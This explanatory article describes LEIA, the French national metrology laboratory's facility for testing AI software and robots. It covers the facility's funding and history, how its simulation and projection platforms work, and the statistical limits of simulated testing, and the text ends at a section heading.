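# LEIA, the French national metrology laboratory's facility for testing AI and robots

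## What LEIA is, who paid for it and how it was built

LEIA, the Laboratoire d'évaluation de l'intelligence artificielle, is a French facility for testing AI software and machines with built-in AI, chiefly robots and smart cameras. It belongs to the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), the national laboratory for measurement and testing. LEIA Simulation tests an algorithm, or a computer model of a robot, entirely in software. LEIA Immersion surrounds a real device with a projected virtual world that moves in step with it. LEIA Action is meant to run physical tests among movable sets, but LNE had not opened it when state inspectors reported on the laboratory in September 2025. LNE's early documents call the three platforms LEIA 1, 2 and 3.

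Metrology is the science of measurement. Metrologists maintain the reference standards behind units such as the kilogram and the second, and work out how far a reading can be trusted. LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2024* lists blood tests, aircraft parts and climate observations among the things that depend on this work. LNE began in 1901 as a testing laboratory inside the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers, a Paris institution for technical education. Since 1978 it has been an *établissement public à caractère industriel et commercial*, the French legal form for a state body that sells services, and it answers to the ministry in charge of industry.

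Most of LNE's income is commercial. The state paid it about 24 million euros in 2024 for reference measurements, research and technical help to government, according to *Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE)* (de Mercey and Pillet, 2025). About 5,000 clients buy calibration, tests, certification and training, which brought in 47.0 million of LNE's 54.8 million euros of turnover that year. The largest contract is for checking breathalysers for the Interior Ministry. LNE has two main sites, one in Paris and one west of the city at Trappes, where it built Immersion.

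The main outside account of LEIA is by Laurent de Mercey and Didier Pillet of the Conseil général de l'économie, an inspectorate of the economics ministry. They interviewed LNE's managers, staff and board members, visited both main sites, and adjusted some wording after LNE and the ministry commented on a draft. They were inspecting management and did not carry out technical tests of the equipment.

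### Why AI needed tests of its own

LNE has evaluated AI since 2008, as Stéphane Jourdain, the head of its Medical Environment Testing Division, explained in DirectIndustry's *France's Plans for AI Evaluation* (2024). The procedure he described has changed little. The testers define the task, collect representative data, have people annotate them with the right answers, run the system and score its output with a metric such as an error rate. Translation and other language tasks have well-established metrics. Images are harder, and annotating them is expensive. For a weeding robot, an agronomist has to mark weed and crop on thousands of close-up photographs, which limits how many the testers can use.

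This procedure is even harder to apply to a robot that moves around a building or a field. In LNE's *Rapport d’activité 2021*, the head of the AI evaluation department explained how AI differs from conventional software, starting with the fact that intelligent systems operate in open environments. A waterproofing test uses a known quantity of water, but nobody can list every combination of light, weather, furniture and passers-by that a delivery robot will meet. LNE describes the number of configurations as almost infinite. Testers therefore have to establish which environments a system works in, and how well it works.

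The same department head pointed out that many AI systems are black boxes, so a tester can study only their inputs and outputs. Their behaviour may also be "non-convex", meaning that a system that works in both bright and dim light may still fail somewhere in between. Some systems keep learning after release, and their behaviour can drift from what the test measured.

Simulation is a good way to handle the problem of open environments, because software can vary a scene far more cheaply than people can rearrange a physical set. It helps much less with the other difficulties. Testing a black-box system in a projected street doesn't make its inner workings any easier to understand, and a system that keeps learning will need to be tested again.

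LNE also argues that buyers need an independent tester, because developers are tempted to test only the cases their product handles well. LNE has an interest in saying so, since it sells that service, but the temptation is real. Jourdain told DirectIndustry in 2024 that standards define the test methods for physical products and that AI still had no equivalent. LNE was therefore building equipment before the test methods were settled, and Jourdain said that keeping the two compatible was one of the laboratory's challenges.

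### From the 2018 plan to the 2024 inauguration

LNE conceived LEIA in 2018, the year the French government launched its national AI strategy. In February 2021 LNE announced the project's first public money, a state grant of 390,000 euros towards an investment of 785,000, with an opening planned for the first half of 2022. The announcement, reproduced in ActuIA's *LNE presents its LEIA platform dedicated to the evaluation of artificial intelligence*, described a single room 6 metres across and 3 metres high, with projection all the way round and new simulation software to drive it.

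In its 2021 activity report, LNE described a larger facility with a central bank of test data and three test environments. The projection room had also grown. It was now 9 metres square and 7 metres high, with a screen 6 metres in diameter and 4.2 metres high. LNE had concentrated on this room during 2021 and expected to finish it in 2022.

LNE inaugurated LEIA Immersion at Trappes on 14 May 2024, about two years after the date it had first given. LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2023* described the laboratory as still under construction, with a projection that now covered 300 degrees instead of the full circle. LEIA Simulation had come into service first, in 2023. It was the least novel part, since LNE had long evaluated AI as software and, according to Jourdain, mainly needed servers and storage to do so.

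Three companies built Immersion as a joint venture. The fullest account of the work comes from one side of it, in Ortec Group's *Making the use of robots in our daily lives safer* (2024), which concerns the engineering firm SOM Ligeron. SOM Ligeron specified the requirements, the main functions and the safety features, carried out the safety studies and risk analysis, and trained LNE's operator in the risks that the simulator and its equipment pose to people. (Ortec Group places the inauguration in June 2024, which cannot be right: DirectIndustry had already reported it on 27 May.)

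Ortec Group names the other two partners, Car&D and 4D-Virtualiz, without describing their shares of the work. Car&D's contribution remains unclear, but a reasonable guess is that 4D-Virtualiz supplied Immersion's simulation software. According to SIDO Lyon's *4D-Virtualiz*, an exhibitor's entry for a technology fair, the company makes a real-time 3D simulator for mobile robots, vehicles and drones. The simulator supports hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real equipment exchanges signals with the simulation as it runs. LNE had said that it would extend an existing simulator for autonomous vehicles, and AgrifoodTEF's *LE.IA Simulation* lists 4D-Virtualiz among the simulators that work with LEIA's software platform.

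### Who paid

The 2021 grant came from France Relance, the French state's 2020 recovery plan, through a programme for industrial investment in the regions. It would have covered 49.7 per cent of the planned 785,000 euros. LNE later said the grant was for LEIA 2, but described the 785,000 euros as the investment required for the whole LEIA platform. The original announcement described only the projection room, so the 785,000 euros was probably the first budget for Immersion.

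That budget roughly doubled. Jourdain put the cost of Immersion at around 1.5 million euros, and compared it with a vibration rig, a conventional piece of test equipment that costs a million or more. De Mercey and Pillet also give 1.5 million, and attribute it to four contributors. Their first entry is 737,000 euros under France Relance, which they divide between Bpifrance (the state investment bank) and LNE, and the table lists the two separately.

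| Source of funds for Immersion | Euros | Share of 1.5 million | Share of 1.669 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| France Relance grant, through Bpifrance | 390,000 | 26.0% | 23.4% |
| LNE, entered under France Relance | 347,000 | 23.1% | 20.8% |
| European Union, through the TEF | 750,000 | 50.0% | 44.9% |
| PRISSMA | 82,000 | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines conurbation | 100,000 | 6.7% | 6.0% |
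| Sum of the entries | 1,669,000 | 111.3% | 100% |

The entries exceed the stated total by 169,000 euros, and de Mercey and Pillet do not explain the difference. The France Relance and European entries alone come to 1.487 million, so the inspectors may have rounded that sum to get the total and left out the two small contributions. Or the project may have cost more than the stated total. In either case, the state grant fell from about half of the planned budget to about a quarter of the final one.

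Of the 737,000 euros, 347,000 came from LNE, apparently as its own contribution to the project that the recovery grant supported. Counting the full amount as recovery money would overstate the state's share, putting it at nearly half. LNE is a public body, but it earns close to 80 per cent of its income itself, so its contribution can't simply be counted as state money.

The European Union was the largest funder, through the Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEF), networks that offer companies subsidised AI tests. LNE's TEF work covers health, smart cities and agriculture. PRISSMA is a French research project on how to approve AI-driven vehicles for use. The conurbation is the local authority for the area around Trappes. Public bodies and publicly funded programmes, excluding LNE itself, supplied 1.322 million euros, or 79 per cent of the itemised sum.

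None of the entries is from France 2030, the later investment plan through which the French state funds AI and other technologies. The two plans are easy to confuse here because, a week after the inauguration, President Macron told an AI gathering at the Élysée that nearly 2.5 billion euros of France 2030 would go to AI. The figure appears in the French government's *France 2030* (2024), a press release of 22 May. Macron also announced a new AI evaluation centre that week, and DirectIndustry covered it in the same article as Immersion.

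De Mercey and Pillet link France 2030 to other LNE work: its AI research in general, and INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security that the government launched in January 2025 with LNE as one of its technical members. The PRISSMA project, which made a small contribution, belongs to the Grands Défis, a series of public innovation programmes that a separate state fund began in 2018. According to the published accounts, France 2030 did not pay for Immersion. The inspectors give no breakdown for Simulation, so it is unclear whether France 2030 paid for any of LEIA.

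### Was LEIA the first of its kind?

In 2021, three years before the projection room opened, LNE called LEIA the world's first "generic platform" for evaluating AI. In its report for 2023, LNE called it "the first multi-approach laboratory in the world". A year later it used softer wording, describing LEIA as the first laboratory of its kind because of its versatility. LNE did not compare LEIA with a named laboratory abroad in any of these statements.

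LEIA's individual methods are not new. Other sites in France also have rooms that surround a subject with projected images. One, described in Université Gustave Eiffel's *Immersive movements simulators (Versailles)*, measures 8.5 by 4.5 metres and has spatial sound and motion tracking, much like Immersion. It is used to study how pedestrians, cyclists and drivers behave. CEA-List, a French public research institute, has a five-sided projection room where people work with digital mock-ups of products. In both rooms the subject is a person, whereas Immersion uses similar equipment on a robot, so its simulator must also work for the robot's sensors.

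Software simulation is more common still. Université Gustave Eiffel runs a platform for automated vehicles that belongs to the same European smart-cities network as LNE. Several of the simulators that LEIA Simulation can use, including Gazebo and Carla, are standard tools in robotics. De Mercey and Pillet expect some of Action's physical test modules, such as rough ground, mazes, door handles and valves, to resemble existing ones at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States' measurement institute.

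The claim now rests on LEIA's combination of simulation, projection and physical tests in one laboratory, for robots from several industries. It depends largely on the word "generic". The test centres that LNE named as partners in 2021 were specialised, one in autonomous vehicles and another, at the Bonn-Rhein-Sieg university of applied sciences in Germany, in robots that assist people. LEIA does cover a wider range than either of those specialities. But it still lacked its physical platform when LNE inaugurated Immersion, and a handful of comparisons, most of them French, cannot establish a world first. LNE's softer wording of 2024 is easier to defend than its 2021 claim.

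## How LEIA tests a system in simulation and in a projected virtual world

A small delivery robot is driving along a pavement at 1 metre per second in the rain when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The robot has to detect the pedestrian and stop in time. This example is invented, but it is close to LNE's work, because in 2021 LNE said that the PRISSMA partners would try out their approval process on driverless shuttles and delivery robots.

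LEIA Simulation could run this encounter entirely in software, while LEIA Immersion could put the real robot on a treadmill in front of a projected street.

### LEIA Simulation: from the client's algorithm to a score

A test starts with the client's algorithm, which turns sensor data such as camera images into a detection, a decision or a driving command. If the algorithm drives a machine, the testers also need a computer model of it, including its dimensions, wheels or legs, and sensor positions. They then build a scene. According to AgrifoodTEF, the agricultural branch of the EU's testing networks, the platform offers adjustable textures, lighting and shadows, simulates collisions and heat images, and lets LNE create new scenarios for a client. The delivery robot's scene would need a pavement, a van, a level of rain, and a pedestrian with a set path and walking speed.

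The simulator and the algorithm then take turns. LNE does not describe its own exchange in detail, but *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), a paper on a simulator for humanoid robots, describes a typical one. The simulator sends the algorithm the images that the robot's cameras would capture and readings of the robot's position and movement. The algorithm returns a command, the simulator carries it out, and the exchange repeats. At intervals the simulator checks whether the robot has completed its task. The run ends when the task is complete or a time limit expires.

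Each exchange would bring the delivery robot a few centimetres closer to the pedestrian. The simulator can record both their positions at every step. The testers can use that record to work out whether the robot hit the pedestrian, how much room it left, and how soon it braked after the pedestrian came into view.

When an algorithm only detects things and doesn't steer anything, the testers can compare each detection with the simulator's record of where a pedestrian was. Nobody has to mark the pedestrian by hand, because the simulator placed it there. This avoids much of the annotation work that makes tests on real photographs so expensive.

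AgrifoodTEF lists five simulators that work with the platform but does not say what LNE uses each one for. Engineers normally use them for different jobs. Unreal Engine, for example, is a video-game engine that draws the scenes.

| Simulator | Usual purpose |
|---|---|
| Gazebo | Testing and comparing the control software of many kinds of robot |
| Isaac Sim | Simulating robots with realistic images and physics, on Nvidia's graphics processors |
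| Carla, with Unreal Engine 4 | Simulating driving in towns, with traffic, pedestrians and weather |
| Simulink 3D Animation, with Unreal Engine 5 | Linking a mathematical model of a machine and its controller to a 3D scene |
| 4D-Virtualiz | Simulating mobile robots, vehicles and drones in real time, with real equipment attached if necessary |

LNE had worked with 4D-Virtualiz before Immersion opened. *Carrying out the first evaluation test campaign in a controlled environment*, by Régnier, Boudali and colleagues, describes a PRISSMA trial from the first half of 2023 in which LNE and Cerema, a public research body, compared physical, simulated and hybrid tests. The simulated tests used a 4D-Virtualiz model of PAVIN, a real fog-testing facility.

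The main advantage of software is the number of conditions it can cover. LNE says that Simulation can test several million variations of an environment. Testers would get a million combinations from just ten settings for each of six conditions, such as rain, daylight, walking speed, clothing, the moment the pedestrian appears and the position of the van.

At real-time speed, a million ten-second runs would take one machine 116 days. Testers can shorten this by running many simulations at once. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes Nvidia's tools for training and testing robots in simulation, which include a system for running evaluations in parallel on graphics processors. LNE says it has high-performance computers for this, but doesn't say how many runs they can complete in a day.

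The other advantage is that testers can replay the same encounter and change only the rain. If the robot stops in a drizzle but not in a downpour, they have good reason to blame the rain, because the virtual pedestrian took exactly the same steps both times, which a human volunteer could not do.

### What a software test leaves out

LNE acknowledges that when it tests a modelled robot in Simulation, it evaluates only the algorithm, without access to a control loop or the robot's own processing time.

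A control loop continually corrects the difference between what a machine should be doing and what it is doing. When the delivery robot's software sends a stop command, a controller brakes the motors, measures how fast the wheels are still turning and adjusts the braking. How the robot stops depends on the motors, the battery and the load. A simulator can include equations for these, but the test depends on how well the equations match the machine.

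A simulation may completely hide the effect of slow processing, because it can pause the simulated street until the algorithm finishes. Suppose, for illustration, that the algorithm takes 20 milliseconds to process an image on a powerful laboratory computer and 200 milliseconds on the robot's cheaper processor. At 1 metre per second, the real robot would travel 18 centimetres further during the extra 180 milliseconds before it reacted.

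Hardware-in-the-loop testing restores these missing parts by running the software on the chips, sensors and motors that it will have in use, while the surroundings remain virtual. The simulator then has to keep up with the real equipment. *Trustworthy AI* (2021), a survey of ways to make AI systems reliable, recommends the method particularly for systems in which delay and power consumption are critical, such as self-driving vehicles.

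### LEIA Immersion: one cycle of the loop

In Immersion, an ordinary camera receives its input as light from a screen, rather than through a cable as in many hardware-in-the-loop tests. The screen is 6 metres across, so a robot in the middle is roughly 3 metres from the picture. LNE made the screen conical to avoid the display faults that right-angled corners cause.

LNE has not explained why the screen covers 300 degrees instead of the full circle it first planned. The circle is 6 metres across, so the 60-degree gap is 3 metres wide and may be the entrance for large machines. The gap should matter little to the delivery robot. If the robot faces the middle of the screen, the picture extends 150 degrees to either side, and only a rear-facing camera would see the gap.

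A hoist lifts the robot and secures it, and an adjustable treadmill keeps it in the centre of the screen. Operators run the test from a control room, which also houses the computers that produce the images and sensor data. Once the robot starts driving, the same cycle repeats many times a second:

1. The robot's camera films the screen, where the pedestrian has just stepped out from behind the van. The robot's own computer processes the image and sends a command to the wheels.
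2. The wheels slow down on the treadmill. Tracking cameras measure how the robot moves in the room, and instruments on the treadmill measure the movement of the belt.
3. The simulator applies the same movement to the robot's digital twin, its copy in the virtual street.
4. The simulator redraws the street from the twin's new position, the projectors display it, and the robot's camera films the new picture.

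The third step needs both measurements, because a robot on a treadmill can drive for a long way without getting any closer to the screen. In the simplest case, where the robot drives straight ahead, the calculation is

twin's speed = speed of the belt + speed of the robot relative to the room.

If the belt runs backwards at 1 metre per second and the robot moves forwards in the room at 0.1 metres per second, the twin must travel at 1.1 metres per second. The treadmill must then speed up slightly to bring the robot back to the centre. Small errors add up over a long drive, so if the belt's instruments read 1 per cent too low, the twin will be a metre short after 100 metres and may meet the pedestrian in the wrong place.

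A fixed smart camera is much simpler to test. It doesn't move, so it needs neither the treadmill nor the tracking. The testers play the scene for the camera and record what its software detects.

The robot in this loop runs on its own motors, battery and computer. If its processor is slow, the pedestrian on the screen keeps walking while the robot computes. LNE says Immersion takes computing power and battery life into account. The treadmill can also put the robot under physical strain. Ortec Group mentions rain, bright glare and obstacles among the test conditions, but the weather is virtual, so the robot does not get wet.

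Loudspeakers add the sound of the scene. They could play traffic noise and the pedestrian's shout so that testers can check whether the robot picks out the shout. This matters most for machines that respond to speech. *Virtual services*, the catalogue of the health testing network TEF-Health, lists personal assistance robots among the devices that LNE can test in Immersion. Such a robot might have to understand a patient while a television is on.

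Immersion gives testers what LNE calls "endless variations" of the environment to choose from, but they can run far fewer of them than in Simulation, because a real robot can't drive faster than real time. If each run takes a minute, including resetting the robot, a seven-hour day allows 420 runs, and a million would take more than nine years of working days. It would make sense to search for failures in Simulation first, then repeat the most worrying cases in Immersion with the real machine.

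### Sensors that a screen cannot fool

An ordinary camera records the light that reaches it from each direction, so it can film a pedestrian on a screen much as it would film one in the street. Other sensors measure properties that a projected picture doesn't reproduce.

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. In Immersion it would detect a curved screen about 3 metres away, whether the pedestrian in the picture was meant to be 2 metres away or 20. Sonar, which times reflected sound, would have the same problem. So would the many 3D cameras that compare the views from two lenses, because they would measure the distance to the screen. A GPS receiver, if it picked up a signal indoors at all, would show the robot standing still in Trappes even while its wheels were turning.

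LNE uses sensor injection, in which the simulator calculates what the sensor would have measured at the twin's position in the virtual street and sends that data to the robot in place of the sensor's own output. AgrifoodTEF's *Evaluation of AI performance based on mixed testing environments* lists 3D cameras, GPS, lidar and sonar among the sensors LNE handles this way. Testers can also imitate a failing sensor. For example, they could remove part of the lidar data and see whether the delivery robot still stops.

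Ordinary cameras sometimes need simulated input too. LNE's descriptions mention a screen around the robot but no projection onto the floor, so a weeding robot whose camera points straight down at the crop would film the treadmill. AgrifoodTEF's *LE.IA Immersion* includes cameras among the sensors whose output the simulator can replace, so the testers could feed such a robot images of plants.

PRISSMA describes in detail how injection works, although at a different facility. In February 2023 Inria, the French computer science institute, tested a self-driving Renault Zoé at Transpolis, a test track. The Zoé was the only real vehicle. A bus, a fire engine and two cars existed only in a simulator, which calculated the lidar reflections they would have produced. Inria merged these with the readings from the real lidar and passed the result to the driving software. In several runs the Zoé avoided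 the bus and then collided with a virtual car hidden behind it, causing no injury or damage.

Inria had to combine the real and virtual worlds so that a virtual bus would hide the real objects behind it. LNE's task is easier in this respect, because the whole street is virtual and the simulator can replace the sensor's entire output. Both have to work fast. Régnier and colleagues explain that each step of the calculation must take much less time than the interval between sensor readings. For a lidar that scans ten times a second, each step must take well under a tenth of a second.

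Injection takes the real sensor out of the test, so a fault in the lidar itself would go unnoticed. It also requires access to the robot's software, which the manufacturer of a sealed product may be unable or unwilling to provide. The projected picture doesn't require this access, so it is especially useful for testing black-box systems.

### Delay, and the figures LNE publishes

The robot keeps moving while the cameras locate it, the simulator moves its twin and redraws the street, and the projectors display the result. The projected street therefore lags behind the robot's actual position.

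LNE's public descriptions of Immersion do not give the total delay, so the following figures are only an illustration. If the delay is 50 milliseconds and the robot drives at 1 metre per second, then

1 m/s × 0.05 s = 0.05 m.

The projected scene lags 5 centimetres behind the robot, so the robot detects the pedestrian slightly too late and stops 5 centimetres further on than it would in the street. This is unimportant if the robot normally stops half a metre short of the pedestrian, but if it normally stops 3 centimetres short, the delay turns a near miss into a collision, and the testers would blame the robot for a fault in the test bench.

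Turning makes the problem worse. A robot that pivots at 90 degrees per second turns 4.5 degrees in 50 milliseconds. On a screen 3 metres away, the picture would be about 24 centimetres out of place.

Injected data can introduce a further error. The projected pedestrian reaches the robot's software through a projector and a camera, while the lidar data arrive more directly. Unless the testers correct for the difference, the two sensors will place the same pedestrian in slightly different positions. OPAL-RT's *4DV-SIMULATOR User Guide* describes an engine in the 4D-Virtualiz simulator that keeps the simulated data consistent in space and time, although it can't by itself remove a delay in a projector.

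According to the guide, an operator can use the display to check whether the simulation is keeping up with the robot. It shows the time spent on physics and on drawing, each as a percentage of the time available for one step. If either figure stays above 100 per cent, the simulator falls behind. A crowded street in heavy rain takes longer to calculate than an empty one.

LNE and the testing networks publish enough for a client to judge whether a machine will fit, but not how accurately the loop works.

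| Specification | Public figure |
|---|---|
| Variations possible in Simulation | Several million |
| Runs per day in Simulation | None |
| Screen in Immersion | 300 degrees, 6 m across, about 4 m high |
| Maximum weight of a robot in Immersion | 2 tonnes |
| Maximum area of a robot in Immersion | 3 square metres |
| Total delay of the loop | None |
| Accuracy of the motion tracking | None |
| Top speed of the treadmill | None |
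| Resolution, brightness and refresh rate of the projectors | None |

The size limits come from AgrifoodTEF. A delivery robot is well within them, but an ordinary car is too big because it covers about 7 or 8 square metres, even though many cars weigh less than 2 tonnes. LNE could still test a car's driving software in Simulation, or its camera separately in Immersion.

LNE may well have measured the missing figures, and their absence doesn't mean that Immersion is slow or inaccurate. A client could ask about them at the technical meetings before a test. But a measurement laboratory would normally state how accurate its instruments are, and here the simulator is part of the instrument. In *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l'IA*, Agnès Delaborde, the head of LNE's AI evaluation department, lists how to calibrate a simulation test bench among the open questions about applying metrology to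 AI.

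## Physical tests, and how realistic LEIA's conditions are

A robot in LEIA Immersion can drive up to a projected door but can't open it. The projected handle has no weight or stiffness, so a gripper has nothing to hold. Stéphane Jourdain told DirectIndustry that when a robot arm reaches for a projected object, LNE tracks whether the arm moves in the right direction and at the right speed. This doesn't test whether the robot can grip the object. LNE designed LEIA Action for tests that need real objects and real ground.

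### What LEIA Action is meant to contain

Jourdain compared Action to the standardised track tests that a car must pass before it goes on sale in France. The sets would resemble containers, with wooden parts representing stairs, a hospital interior or a factory floor. Testers could swap the sets, change the lighting and temperature, and simulate different times of day. Tracking cameras would measure the robot's movements, as they do in Immersion.

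AgrifoodTEF's catalogue entry *LE.IA Action* lists rough ground and mazes for testing movement. For manipulation, it lists door handles, valves and "6D positioning", which means getting an object or gripper to the right position in three dimensions and the right angle about three axes.

LNE's service page also lists decision-making, reaction time and the ability to move in the dark. Testing in the dark is a good reason to have a physical set, because most projectors emit some light even when they display black.

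### How a NIST robot test works

LNE takes the movement and manipulation modules from designs by NIST, the US measurement institute. NIST developed many of its robot tests for machines that emergency services send into collapsed buildings or towards suspected bombs. The standards body ASTM International publishes the tests. Much of the apparatus is plywood and timber, so other laboratories can build the same course cheaply.

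In one test of rough ground, the robot drives repeated figures of eight around two posts in a walled lane. The floor is made of short ramps that slope at 15 degrees in alternating directions, so the robot pitches and rolls as it moves. A tester times the laps and records a failure if the robot tips over, gets stuck or needs someone to free it. The result is a completion rate and a speed.

The number of laps matters because an unreliable robot can get lucky. Suppose a robot completes 80 per cent of its laps in the long run. Its chance of completing ten in a row is

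0.8¹⁰ = 0.107.

Ten clean laps give the testers about 89 per cent confidence that the true completion rate is above 80 per cent, but they don't show that it is close to 99 per cent.

This kind of test suits a metrology laboratory, since anyone can measure the ramps and repeat the test. But NIST designed many of these tests for remote-controlled robots, so the scores partly reflect the human driver's skill. To test AI, LNE would have to give the robot a goal and let it find its own way. LNE would also have to decide how to score a robot that decides not to cross the ramps, which may be sensible. De Mercey and Pillet wrote only that Action's modules "could" partly resemble NIST's, so LNE may not have settled these questions by the time of their inspection.

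### Surviving the heat and deciding well in it

Action's climatic chamber is separate from the equipment LNE already uses to test ordinary products, though the two are easy to confuse. LNE's *Climatic tests* lists chambers of 0.1 to 95 cubic metres, with temperatures from −70 to +200 °C, along with salt spray, low pressure and artificial sunlight. Staff use these tests to find corrosion, cracked parts and failing electronics, and can check that a product works before and after exposure.

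LNE also tests products under vibration. According to its *Rapport d'activité 2025*, its new rig can produce accelerations of up to 200 times gravity and test specimens of up to 2 tonnes, though not both at once. Electromagnetic tests check whether a device interferes with nearby equipment or is affected by it.

A machine can pass all of these tests without anyone examining its decisions. In 2025 the company Alseamar brought LNE an autonomous underwater glider for observing the oceans. It needed the CE marking that many products must carry to be sold in the EU. LNE evaluated the glider's radio equipment and tested its electromagnetic compatibility and electrical safety, but those tests don't measure how well it chooses its course.

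In Action's chamber, the robot would have to work at different temperatures. The delivery robot from the earlier example might survive a night at −10 °C undamaged but brake badly in the morning, because a cold battery delivers less power. At 45 °C its processor might slow down to avoid overheating, and the robot would react later to the pedestrian. Testers would find these problems only by giving the robot a task while it was hot or cold. LNE's largest existing chamber has about the volume of a room 6 metres long, 5 metres wide and 3 metres high, so LNE could probably run simple versions of such a test without Action.

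### Has Action opened?

LNE and AgrifoodTEF both describe Action in the present tense, as though clients could already book it, but in September 2025 de Mercey and Pillet expected it to launch "in the years to come".

The inspectors' account is more reliable on this point, because LNE's director general received their draft in July 2025 and could have corrected it. LNE's service page is undated, but it mentions INESIA, the AI evaluation institute launched in January 2025, so it doesn't just repeat the original plans and could have been written after the inspection.

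However, LNE's report for 2025 gives no sign of an opening. Its calendar of the year includes the inauguration of the vibration rig in June and of a quantum measurement platform in December, but nothing about Action, and its article on AI mentions Immersion but not Action. LNE doesn't appear to have announced an opening in 2026 either. Action was almost certainly still closed at the end of 2025, and probably still is.

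In AgrifoodTEF's *Performance evaluation of AI and robotics based on physical testing environments*, LNE offers farming companies physical tests that take 3 to 12 months. The main limit is the size of the device. But LNE can test robots physically without Action. It helped run the ROSE challenge, a series of trials for weeding robots, in which it used both databases and real farm plots and evaluated everything from spotting the weed to removing it.

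### Coverage against realism

LNE justifies having three platforms by the trade-off between realism and the number of environments a test can cover. Jourdain gave the example of a robot for a nursing home. A physical test requires a copy of the home, and different stairs might change the result. Simulation can provide many different homes but lacks realism, while Action would be more realistic but could cover few homes.

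LNE called the projection room the "best possible compromise" in its report for 2021, before the room existed, and again in its report for 2023. In the later report, the phrase appears beside a diagram in which LNE rated each platform for exhaustiveness and realism. The diagram includes no measurements of either.

The trade-off exists, but "realism" here covers both the machine and its surroundings, and the platforms differ in which of these is real.

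| Platform | Machine | Surroundings | Range of situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Computer model, or software alone | Computer model | Very wide |
| Immersion | Real | Projected or computed | Wide, but each run takes real time |
| Action, as planned | Real | Physical sets | Narrow |

Immersion tests a real machine, but in a street as artificial as the one in Simulation. If the simulator renders rain badly, the rain will be unrealistic on both platforms. Immersion may be less realistic than Simulation in some respects. For example, a low sun can dazzle a camera in a real street, but a projected sun is only as bright as the projector. A purely software test can calculate the washed-out image that the camera would have produced.

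Delaborde described the platforms more carefully in a talk on metrology and AI, where he said that Immersion takes "physical constraints" into account. The talk also included a fourth kind of test, on databases, which allows detailed statistical analysis of precisely chosen situations. A database of street photographs shows real rain, glare and pedestrians. The photographs don't change when the robot brakes, but for testing only whether the robot's software detects pedestrians, they may be more realistic than anything in Immersion.

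LNE's claims about Immersion's realism vary in strength. LNE told DirectIndustry (2024) that the platform tests AI "more tangibly and realistically", which is fair as a comparison with testing software alone, particularly for reaction time and movement. AgrifoodTEF's general entry, *Laboratory of Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (LE.IA)*, lists "dynamic and realistic test scenarios" without comparing them to anything.

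Guillaume Avrin, a former head of AI evaluation at LNE, offers a better standard in *Artificial intelligence evaluation*, where he calls for reproducible experiments that are "representative of the real operating conditions". For the delivery robot, this would mean testing it in the situations it will meet, in roughly the right proportions, and getting the same reactions from it as a real street would. A projected street could look very convincing without meeting either requirement.

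### What a million successful runs would establish

LNE advertises several million variations in Simulation. Suppose that the delivery robot gets through a million simulated encounters without hitting anyone.

If each encounter is an independent random draw, a robot that fails with probability p will pass all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can then look for the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record:

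(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

With 95 per cent confidence, the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30, a plausible number on a physical set | About 10% |
| 420, one day in Immersion at a minute per run | About 0.7% |
| 1,000,000, in Simulation | About 0.0003%, or 3 in a million |

The last figure is a good reason to test software in simulation, but it depends on the million encounters being a random sample. The earlier grid of ten settings for each of six conditions isn't random. It gives a midnight downpour the same weight as a dry afternoon, although the robot may make most of its deliveries on dry afternoons. It also skips the values between the settings, where some AI systems fail.

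Even with a proper random sample, the limit applies only to the simulated streets. Suppose the simulator contains no wheelchairs, but one real encounter in a hundred involves a person in a wheelchair, and the robot fails to stop in half of those encounters. It would fail in 0.5 per cent of all real encounters, about 1,700 times the limit that the million runs seemed to establish, and another million runs in the same simulator wouldn't reveal the problem.

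More runs can't correct a mistake in the simulator's physics. Metrologists distinguish random error, which shrinks when they average many measurements, from systematic error, which affects every measurement in the same way. If the simulated wet pavement has too much grip, the robot will stop in too short a distance in every run, and the results will be repeatable but wrong.

LNE researchers know that their test tools have their own uncertainties. The Académie des technologies (2024), reporting on a session with LNE, named evaluating that uncertainty as a challenge for new ways of measuring AI. For systems that learn from labelled examples, LNE was focusing on uncertainty from the data and from repeatability. Measuring repeatability is useful, but it wouldn't reveal the slippery pavement. Testers would need a reference value from outside the simulator to do that, and Delaborde's talk listed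 the lack of reference methods and values among the field's problems.

### How far apart simulated and physical results can be

The gap between results in simulation and on a physical robot can be very large. Le Fil Robotique's *Entretien avec José António Bernardo, chef de projet R&D chez ABMI Groupe* (2026) describes a project that combined a robot arm with machine vision. According to Bernardo, a research project manager, the team's neural network detected 99.4 per cent of the points of interest in simulation and 27 per cent on the physical robot. After several months of work, the team had reduced the gap to 8 percentage points.

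The manufacturer's positioning function returned the status "OK" while the arm was still 24 millimetres from its target. Bernardo's team recalculated the joint movements and cut the error to 1.8 millimetres. A simulator that treated the "OK" as correct would have shown the arm reaching its target every time.

This is one engineer's account of one project, so it doesn't establish how large the gap is at LEIA. It does show that a robot can score nearly perfectly in simulation and still hardly work in reality. It also suggests that engineers can close much of the gap if they have a physical robot to check against.

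Simulated scores can be wrong even as measurements of simulated performance. In 2026 researchers audited seven simulated benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, for robots that handle objects. Le Fil Robotique's *Plus rapide et meilleur ?* (2026) reports that bugs and design limits in the benchmarks distorted the evaluation of methods for speeding up models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. LEIA's scenarios are also software, so a client could reasonably ask LNE how it checks them for bugs.

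To measure the gap properly, testers would need to put several robots through the same tasks in simulation and in the physical world, then compare both the rankings and the scores. If three robots succeeded in 95, 85 and 75 per cent of simulated runs, but in 60, 50 and 40 per cent of physical ones, the rankings would match, and a buyer could use the simulated results to choose between them. But an authority that required 90 per cent reliability and relied on the simulated scores would approve a robot that fails in 40 per cent of its physical runs.

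Such a study also needs many physical runs. If a robot succeeds about 91 per cent of the time, a success rate measured over 30 runs is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way. A trial of that size could easily miss Bernardo's remaining gap of 8 points.

### PRISSMA and the missing comparison

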